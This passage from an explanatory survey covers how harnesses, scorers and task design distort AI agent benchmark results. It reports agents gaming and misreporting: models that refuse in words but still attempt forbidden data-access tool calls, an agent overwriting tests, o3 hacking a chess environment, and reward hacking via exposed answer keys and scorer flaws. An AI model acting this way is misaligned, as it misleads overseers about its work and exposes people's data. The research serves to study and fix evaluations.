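OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause two months earlier. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with this harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that suit its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra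 showed a similar effect.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, using the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built. It also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and simulations of the games. ARC-AGI-3 counts only inputs that affect the game as actions, so an agent can test a plan thousands of times in its own simulation without using any actions. ARC Prize treats these results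 as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

### When the harness makes the decisions

Some harnesses do so much of the task that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, a test of collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. The task is to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and submit a clean set of records. The original harness did all of this automatically. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

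The team gave these decisions to the models. It also replaced the scorer, which had graded the form of a submission without checking whether the records were right. Eight models then scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test with seven models, neither change alone was enough to separate them.

The zeros are hard to interpret because models now had to write out all the records themselves, so a weak model could fail either by making bad decisions or by not reproducing a long list correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the harness wrote out the records and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after an error. No model chose to skip in any of the 120 runs, so this version didn't measure how well models made that decision.

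Their rule for interpreting a score as a measure of the model is

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

Here $D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure, and $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set the harness leaves to the model. If a harness looked up Leo's order number and filled it in, a correct result couldn't show that the model can find the right order. τ-bench has four ways of running the agent, and Zhang and colleagues found that switching between them moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models.

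### Asking, declining, undoing and handing over

Sometimes a benchmark leaves the best action off the list of permitted actions, or permits it but gives no credit for it. Suppose Leo asks to change "my order" when he has two open orders, and the test has no simulated customer for the agent to ask. An agent that picks one at random changes the right order half the time, so its expected score is 0.5, while an agent that stops instead of guessing scores 0.

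A designer could change this by subtracting $c$ points for a wrong change and giving 0 for stopping. An agent that is right with probability $p$ would then expect $p - c(1-p)$ points from acting. Acting would beat stopping only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the agent should act only if it is more than 75% sure. With $c = 0$, as in most benchmarks, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

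Another solution is to score whether the agent asks for clarification. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a user wants theatre tickets for "the product leads", paid for with "the card we used last time". The account has several saved cards, and nobody has said who the product leads are. The agent passes only if it notices these gaps before it tries to book. In the run shown in the paper, it booked anyway, as agents often do when a request is unclear.

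Declining has similar problems in tests without an option like OSWorld's FAIL action. The tools also determine whether an agent can undo a mistake. τ-bench's airline has a tool that cancels a reservation but none that reinstates one. An agent that cancels the wrong booking and notices can apologise and make a new booking, but it can't restore the database to the state needed to pass. It gets 0, the same as an agent that never noticed. In ARC-AGI-3, Undo is available in some games, but it counts as an action like any other.

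Handing a case to a human employee doesn't change a shop's database, so a check of the database's final state scores it the same as doing nothing, whether or not the agent was right to hand the case over.

The action space also affects whether a person can intervene. Chen and colleagues note that screen agents work in small, visible steps, which people can monitor and correct, while one tool call can have large effects that are hard to reverse. *ClawGUI* (2026) similarly notes that users can't watch or interrupt command-line operations. Someone watching a screen agent edit Leo's address could stop it before it clicked "Save", but a function call would take effect at once unless the harness paused for approval.

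### Step limits

A limit on the number of steps rules out every solution that takes longer. With function calls, an agent could change Leo's address in three steps by looking up Leo, looking up the order and changing the address. With a mouse and keyboard, it might have to open the order list, open the order, click "Edit", click, clear and type in two separate boxes, save, and reopen the order to check the result. Those 11 steps would leave four for correcting mistakes under the 15-step limit in the original OSWorld experiments. Skipping the final check would save a step and do no harm unless the agent had made an error.

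ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra actions even when an agent finishes the game. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for exceeding the human baseline is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Restarting the level doesn't cancel the penalty. According to the agent instructions reproduced in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), RESET uses up the action budget and leaves the level's action count unchanged. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the agent also can't restart the whole game or return to a completed level. These rules suit a test of how efficiently an agent learns, but in a test of office work they would discourage an agent from checking before it acts.

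### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent that can write messages and call tools can refuse a request in a message but still carry it out with a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored messages and tool calls separately. They tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Each field had four or five simulated tools, seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data and two with requests for permitted data. Some of the requests for forbidden data used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

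The researchers ran each scenario with three sets of standing instructions. One was neutral, one told the model to check that every action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools. They also varied the wording of the request and whether software monitored or blocked the tool calls. They repeated every combination three times and analysed 17,420 runs.

For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. The main measures are:

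$$\text{TC-safe}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(x) = \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{T-safe}(x) = \text{refusal}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{pii}(x)$$

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{T-safe}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x)$$

A run is T-safe if the model's final message refuses the request and contains none of the personal data planted in the tools. A run is a GAP case if it is T-safe but the model attempted a forbidden call. A benchmark that scored only the final message would record a GAP case as a successful refusal.

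All six models sometimes refused a request but still attempted the forbidden call. Even with the safety instructions, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with forbidden requests. With the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave safe refusals in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

These figures are less alarming than they first appear, because the scorer reads the final message, which comes after the tool calls. A model might fetch a patient's records and then refuse to share them. A final-state check would miss the call, but Cartagena and Teixeira still count it as a violation because in a real system the query would already have reached the data.

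A model can also get a high TC-safe score by not using tools. With neutral instructions, Claude was TC-safe, meaning it made no forbidden call, in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the TC-safe rate was only 11% to 24% across all six models. The simulated tools returned data without any login or permission check, so the results measure what models attempt, but not how often a real system would let them succeed.

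Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data into messages for every model. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls, although the study could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 points. A benchmark that blocks an action and scores only the result can't distinguish an agent that repeatedly attempts the action from one that never does.

### What papers disclose about the harness

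Readers can allow for these effects only if a paper describes its harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model that differed by about ten points. The scores came from different harnesses, one of which had since changed version, and the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

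An audit covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents, such as sets of maths or coding questions. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for disclosure in each of five areas: the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

Seven of the eight agent papers scored 0.5 out of 1 for the harness, and the eighth, SWE-bench, scored 0. To get 1, a paper had to identify the exact software image of its environment by a digital fingerprint, and none did. Several gave only a version label, which developers can later attach to different software. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the agents.

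The agent average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table would be 0.36 without the harness category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks. This contradicts their suggestion that the category pulls the average down.

The audit is a small pilot. One person scored each paper once, and a second auditor might have disagreed about several scores. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the public code page. SWE-bench's score of 0 is debatable because its original experiments had no agent loop to describe. The audit covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well later papers or company announcements describe the harnesses behind their scores.

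## How do benchmarks decide that a task is done, and how often are they wrong?

When a run ends, the scorer checks whether the agent did the task, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false pass gives credit for missing or incorrect work, and a false failure gives no credit for correct work. Every scorer examines only part of a run, and that part largely determines which mistakes it makes.

In an invented example, Nadia Osei asks an office agent to add up her three train receipts for March, put the total on an expense form and email her manager about the claim. The receipts come to £86.40. A scorer could inspect the form, the agent's reply, the email or the steps the agent took.

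### Comparing the final state

For a final-state check, the designer specifies what the environment should look like at the end, and a program compares this with the actual final state. In Nadia's case, the program would open the saved form, read the amount and return 1 if it is 86.40. It would return 1 whether the agent added up the receipts or copied the same figure from Nadia's February claim.

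Zhu and colleagues, who wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks, recommend that a check of the final state accept every state a proper solution could produce. It should cover things the agent had no reason to change as well as things it had to change. The required state should also be complex enough that a trivial change won't produce it. τ-bench checks the whole database, but OSWorld checks only the parts of the computer that matter to the task, so an agent there can do damage elsewhere and still pass.

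A check can also stop working when the thing it inspects changes. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and the scorer found information on a page through labels in the page's code. Changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section by the time Zhu and colleagues tested them. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.

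### Running tests on code

SWE-bench scores a patch with two sets of tests that the model can't see, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass with the patch, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The scorer applies the patch, runs both sets and gives credit only if every test passes.

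Tests miss any behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values went wrong when some values were missing. In the project's test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. The agent IBM SWE-1.0 wrote a patch that removes missing x values and missing y values separately, then stops with an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the test, but a user with one missing x value and no missing y values still can't draw the curve.

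Correct code can also fail the tests. In one SWE-bench problem, a user asks that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention. A solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before the tests check anything. OpenAI calls such tests narrow, and calls tests wide if they cover work that isn't in the description. For example, one mathematics problem describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

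Some benchmarks generate random inputs instead and compare the agent's output with that of a program known to be correct. KernelBench does this for kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Zhu and colleagues found that some of its functions give the same output for almost any random input. One is

$$\text{relu}(x-2) = \max(0,\, x-2)$$

If every random $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, and a kernel that returns 0 without calculating anything passes. KernelBench also varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory. To measure the effect, the team had the language model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write extra tests. They checked those tests by hand and ran them on a large set of existing kernels. The share of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had reported.

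### Matching text and web addresses

When the task is to find something out, the simplest scorer compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. If the stored answer is "£86.40" and the scorer requires an exact match, an agent that replies "the total is £86.40" fails. A substring match, which looks for the stored answer anywhere in the reply, accepts that reply, but it also accepts "the total is not £86.40" and a reply that lists every amount in Nadia's inbox.

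A benchmark that compares results instead of wording can still reject a reasonable answer. BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, runs the agent's query and compares its output with that of a stored query. One question asks for the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, and the scorer rejects whichever output differs from the stored query's.

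In some tasks, WebArena also compares the address of the page where the agent stopped with the expected address. A match shows that the agent reached the page, but not what it did there. A strict comparison can also fail an agent that is on the right page, because a site may show the same page at several addresses, for example with and without a search filter.

### Asking a language model to judge

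A simple comparison can't decide whether Nadia's email to her manager is good, so a designer can instead write a rubric, a list of questions such as "Does the email state the amount?" and "Is it addressed to her manager?". A language model, called an LLM judge, reads the email and answers each question, and a program adds up the points. An LLM judge can accept wordings that nobody predicted, but it can also accept wrong answers.

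Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted wrong answers. In one task, the agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. The judge also accepted an empty reply for tasks whose right answer is "N/A".

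*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks, limits how much of the score depends on model judges. Judges award 11.53% of all points, and at most half of the points for any task. They answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade. Before using a judge's instructions, the designers tested them with several models on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones, and kept only instructions that were consistently accurate.

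Those precautions can't control which model other researchers use. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports tests that used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge. A model judging its own work might overlook a mistake it made as the agent.

### Scoring the result or the steps

A step-by-step check examines the trace. In the strictest form, the scorer compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence written by the designer. For Nadia's claim, the sequence might be to open the three receipts, fill in the form and send the email. An agent that takes the three fares from her bank statement would fail despite reaching the right total. A looser check requires certain events, in any order, and forbids others.

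Some designers score only the result so that they don't fail such an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state with a list of checkpoints and ignores the order in which the agent reached them, so different solutions can pass. But a result can look right even though the agent reached it badly. An agent could guess Nadia's total, or email the wrong manager first and then send a second message to the right one.

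*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the two kinds of score can diverge. In the paper, a run is executable throughout if every tool call was valid when the agent made it. A call is valid if the tool exists, the format is right, the call's preconditions hold, and any record it refers to is already available. The scorer is an ordinary program that replays the calls until it reaches an invalid one. It needs no reference sequence, so an agent can take any valid route.

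In one condition, GPT-5.4 first wrote a plan and then followed it without anyone checking it. On 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, it succeeded in 94% of the runs, but only 47% were executable throughout. Rezaeian and colleagues split the success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,r$$

Here $q$ is the share of runs that were executable throughout, $s$ is the success rate among those runs, and $r$ is the success rate among the others. With $q = 0.47$ and an overall success rate of 0.94, $r$ is smallest when $s = 1$, which gives $r = (0.94 - 0.47)/0.53 \approx 0.89$. So the agent succeeded in at least about 89% of the runs in which it made an invalid call. A separate check of the plan before the run raised the share of fully executable runs to 94%.

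Whether the invalid calls matter depends on the task. Often the tool rejects the call, the agent tries again and nobody is worse off. But if each failed call costs money or requires an employee to step in, a 47% rate is a serious weakness that the success rate doesn't show. The measure also misses errors made with valid calls, such as filing Nadia's claim under a colleague's name, if the expense system allowed it.

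A designer can combine the two approaches by scoring the result and only the steps required for that result to be acceptable. In τ-bench, a scorer could look for the customer's explicit confirmation and ignore the other steps. For tests that check requirements during a run, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting coverage, the share of required checks that took place before their deadline. If Nadia's employer requires a check of the amount before submission and a check of the recipient before the email, and only the first happens in time, coverage is 50%. A check counts toward coverage even if it was done badly.

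Partial credit is another way to report more than pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. The binary score is the share of tasks on which the agent earns every point, and the partial score is the average share of points earned across all tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the paper, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The tasks it completed contributed 20.6 points to the partial score and the other 79.4% of tasks contributed 34.2, so it earned about 43% of the points on average on the tasks it didn't complete.

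Both binary and partial scores have drawbacks. A binary score gives zero both to an agent that forgot a final check and to one that did nothing. A partial score gives credit for steps that may be useless on their own, such as filling in an expense form but never submitting it. On the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, the binary scores fell towards zero while the partial scores stayed high. Someone who wants to know how often an agent can finish a long job unaided needs the binary score.

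### Succeeding every time

One successful run doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

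The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials out of $n$. A benchmark calculates these values for each task and averages them.

Suppose an agent handles Nadia's claim correctly in 6 of 8 trials. Of the 70 ways to choose four trials, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is $15/70 \approx 0.21$. With only two failures, any four trials must include a success, so pass@4 is 1. The same eight runs therefore give a success rate of 75%, a pass^4 of 21% and a pass@4 of 100%.

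The average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. If an agent has a 75% chance on every task, its pass^4 is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. Another agent might always succeed on half of the tasks and succeed half the time on the rest. Its average is also 75%, but its pass^4 is $(1 + 0.5^4)/2 \approx 0.53$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}[p^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[p])^k$$

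where $p$ is the chance of success under conditions that the repeated runs share, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the prompt. A large gap between the two sides is a reason to look for such a condition before treating the runs as independent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the estimates also assume one trial doesn't affect the next. If the first run submits Nadia's claim and nobody resets the form, the second run starts with the work already done. Repeating a run doesn't correct a bad scorer either, because an agent that earns a false pass every time has a perfect pass^k.

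### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues looked for such faults systematically. They collected benchmarks from the release announcements and technical reports that eight AI companies published between January 2024 and March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences. They narrowed the resulting 78 benchmarks to 17 that test agents. They combined what they found in these with earlier reports of faults, established practice in software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks.

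The resulting Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three parts. The part on task validity covers, for example, whether the agent can reach the stored answers and whether anyone has shown that each task is solvable. The part on outcome validity has separate questions for each type of scorer. The last part covers reporting, including whether a paper gives the result of an agent that does nothing.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks with public code and gave one point for each item satisfied. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and none met every reporting item. The percentages in the second and third columns below come from the checklist's website.

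| Benchmark and what it tests | Outcome validity | Task validity | Size of a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 100 | 90 | No estimate |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 100 | 100 | No estimate |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 100 | 60 | No estimate |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 50 | 100 | Doing nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 66.7 | 80 | Chrome section 28 points too low for one agent |
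| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 50 | 80 | 100% possible without solving a task |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 50 | 100 | Wrong patches can pass about 5% of tasks |
| BIRD (database queries) | 50 | 60 | No estimate |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 50 | 40 | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | 0 | 80 | Correctness about 31 points too high |

The percentages count satisfied items, so they aren't error rates. KernelBench's 0 means that it met none of the items for its type of scorer, and most of its verdicts could still be right. (The SWE-Lancer fault let an agent overwrite the tests, which belongs with the other ways of earning points dishonestly.)

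The τ-bench result comes from an agent that immediately ends every conversation. It passes the 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks in which the agent should refuse, as with Ana Ruiz's refund request. An agent that sends the customer the entire database passes slightly more, 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks also require the agent to give the customer a piece of text that appears in the database.

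Zhu and colleagues compare the silent agent's 38% with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The gap widens when tasks are repeated. Doing nothing gives the same result every time, so the silent agent's pass^k is 38% for any $k$, while the pass^k of an agent that succeeds only sometimes falls as $k$ grows. The 38% is better understood as a baseline that an airline score must exceed before it is evidence of skill. Zhu and colleagues describe the fault as overestimating performance by 38%, but that is true only for an agent with no ability, because an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the policy and refuses has earned its point.

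WebArena overestimates agents' performance because its substring matching ignores irrelevant text added to an answer and its judge accepts empty replies. The error is at most 5.2%, which is small compared with the gap between WebArena's first agents and people, but it could change the ranking of agents with similar scores.

The assessment is inconsistent in places. The paper uses the silent agent as its main example of a task-validity failure, but gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and records the fault under outcome validity. It criticises WebArena for using a judge without testing the judge's accuracy, but the paper's detailed assessment says that WebArena's designers did test it. For SWE-bench Verified, the share of wrong leaderboard positions is 24% in the introduction and 40.9% in the appendix. The experiments are stronger evidence than the percentages, since anyone can repeat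 a run with an agent that does nothing.

### What designers have repaired

The team also used the checklist to repair a benchmark of its own, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent adds a command to a database query so that the database pauses if some statement about its contents is true. The agent can then work out what the database contains by timing the replies. The scorer looked for the word SLEEP, the pause command, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never carry it out. This fault raised measured performance by 32.5%.

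Agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often, which revealed a second fault. The attack required them to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they could also contact the server directly from their own part of the network. Once the team blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimate in CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points in total, and that security experts confirmed this.

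*SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking rules in τ-bench's airline tasks and retail customers who ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several, even though the benchmark's designers had run repeated trials to remove such ambiguities. It corrected both sets and released them as τ-Bench Verified. On Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. In some of the discarded tasks, the stored answer required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail.

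Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since adopted many outside contributors' corrections to its airline, retail and telephone-support tasks. In March 2026 *τ²-Bench*'s maintainers released a new version, τ³-bench, with corrected task sets, and now mark the original τ-bench code as outdated. Correcting stored answers doesn't by itself stop a silent agent from passing tasks that should end in a refusal.

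*OSWorld 2.0* deals more directly with OSWorld's trouble with changing websites by running its own copies of 31 web services, so a company's redesign can't break a task. Its designers also looked for false passes and false failures before release. For example, a task that asks for the shortest walking route could produce a false pass if the scorer checked only the places along the way, because it would then accept a driving route.

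### An audit of 150 failed runs

Most of the checklist's examples are faults that raise scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults that lower them, by checking whether the agent had really failed in 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently read every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed in some way and 30 on which they agreed. For the remaining 46, Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared answer.

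They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the scorer rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible as supplied. Five more runs didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Scorer rejected good work | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
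| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The causes differed between benchmarks. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five posts that each recommended a single book, but the text match rejected its answer. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, but one task still asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

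The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WorkArena, which tests office workflows, had no detected errors in 24 runs. But if 10% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. Even the overall error rate has a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

The reviewers also disagreed with one another. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Those runs were unusually hard to judge because they included every disagreement between the models. When the team removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found fewer cases in which the scorer had rejected good work, 8 instead of 14.

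Because every run in the sample was a recorded failure, the audit provides no information about false passes. This limits what it can say about an agent's score. Leave broken tasks aside, and let $p_0$ be the reported success rate, $a$ the share of passes that are wrong and $b$ the share of failures that are wrong. The corrected success rate is

$$p = p_0(1-a) + (1-p_0)\,b$$

If the audit's rate for rejected good work ($b \approx 0.107$) applied to an agent with a reported score of 40%, and none of its passes were false, its real success rate would be $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.107 \approx 46\%$. If 16% of its passes were false, the two kinds of error would cancel out and its real success rate would be 40%. Zhu and colleagues use a version of this formula in an example for BIRD, where they set both $a$ and $b$ at 11.65%. With those rates, a reported 40% becomes about 42%. The two rates may not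 be equal, though, and checking requires auditing a benchmark's passes as well as its failures.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark.

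OpenAI chose 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that were implemented differently. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior the problem description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had other faults.

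The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI selected. Tests that reject correct code make problems hard to pass, so this sample was bound to overrepresent them. The faulty problems number 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the other 362 problems might also have faults, including tests that are too easy to pass.

If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, close to what models had already scored. Some models seem to have had such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's later release notes. When a test is narrow, whether a model passes can depend on whether it knows the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench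 Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter examined all the tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then checked only the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

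This percentage represents its whole benchmark better than the 59.4% represents SWE-bench Verified, because the filter was applied to every task. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, and any faults there would raise the total. The engineers formed their own opinion first but could then read the filter's analysis, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

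Models can pass some of the tasks that this audit counts as broken. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, it must have passed at least 105.

Some of those passes may be false. One of OpenAI's four categories is tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Other passes may come from models that guessed or remembered what an overly strict test required. The audit doesn't report a corrected score for any model, so it doesn't show whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

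## How do agents earn points without doing the task?

Some of SWE-bench Pro's tests check too little, so an agent that stops too early can pass them by accident. An agent can also earn points without solving the task itself, for example by copying someone else's published solution.

Earning points without doing the task is called specification gaming or, in many papers, reward hacking. Researchers observed it in games long before language models could play them. In Bellemare and colleagues' comparison, an agent that did nothing scored higher at Atari Tennis than every learning agent, because the reward counted points and the agent avoided losing any by never playing.

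*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which some reasoning models played chess against an opponent they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the chess environment in 88% of runs, without any hint that it should. Chat models such as GPT-4o did so only after explicit encouragement.

### The task that the agent really faces

Suppose a benchmark gives an agent 40 invoices, 20 of which contain a mistake, and scores the share of mistakes that it finds. The designers have left the answer key in a folder that the agent can read. They intend the agent to check the invoices, but the score depends only on the list of mistakes it submits, and the agent can produce a better list in less time by opening the key.

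Shao and colleagues conclude that every available action that can raise the score belongs to the effective task. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all strategies that the test makes possible, $\Pi_D$ the smaller set that the designers had in mind, and $R(\pi)$ the score that strategy $\pi$ earns. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)]$$

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent with more options can still do the work honestly. Adding a tool can raise the left side but can't lower it. A web browser, for instance, adds many strategies that the designers haven't considered. The reward doesn't depend on which strategies they intended. A written rule against opening the key doesn't change the reward unless the scorer checks whether the agent obeyed it.

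### From an exposed shortcut to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues break the problem into a chain of three events:

$$\text{Expose} \longrightarrow \text{Exploit} \longrightarrow \text{Mislead}$$

A score misleads when the test exposes a shortcut, such as a readable answer key, the agent uses it, and people take the score as evidence of the intended ability. The score is still good evidence if the agent never opens the key, or opens it but doesn't use it in its submission, although the agent's owner might then worry about the agent's honesty. A score can also mislead when the agent had no strategy. In one case from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks, the scorer gave full credit to an empty submission.

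They measure the size of the distortion with the Mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

$S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. If the agent finds all 20 faulty invoices with the key, but only 12 after the designers remove it, $G = 1.00 - 0.60 = 0.40$. In a real case, the team built a test in which an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which, but the order of the variables gave away part of the answer. A method that used the order scored 0.639 and one that didn't scored 0.018, so $G = 0.621$.

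They had a suitable comparison score for only five cases.

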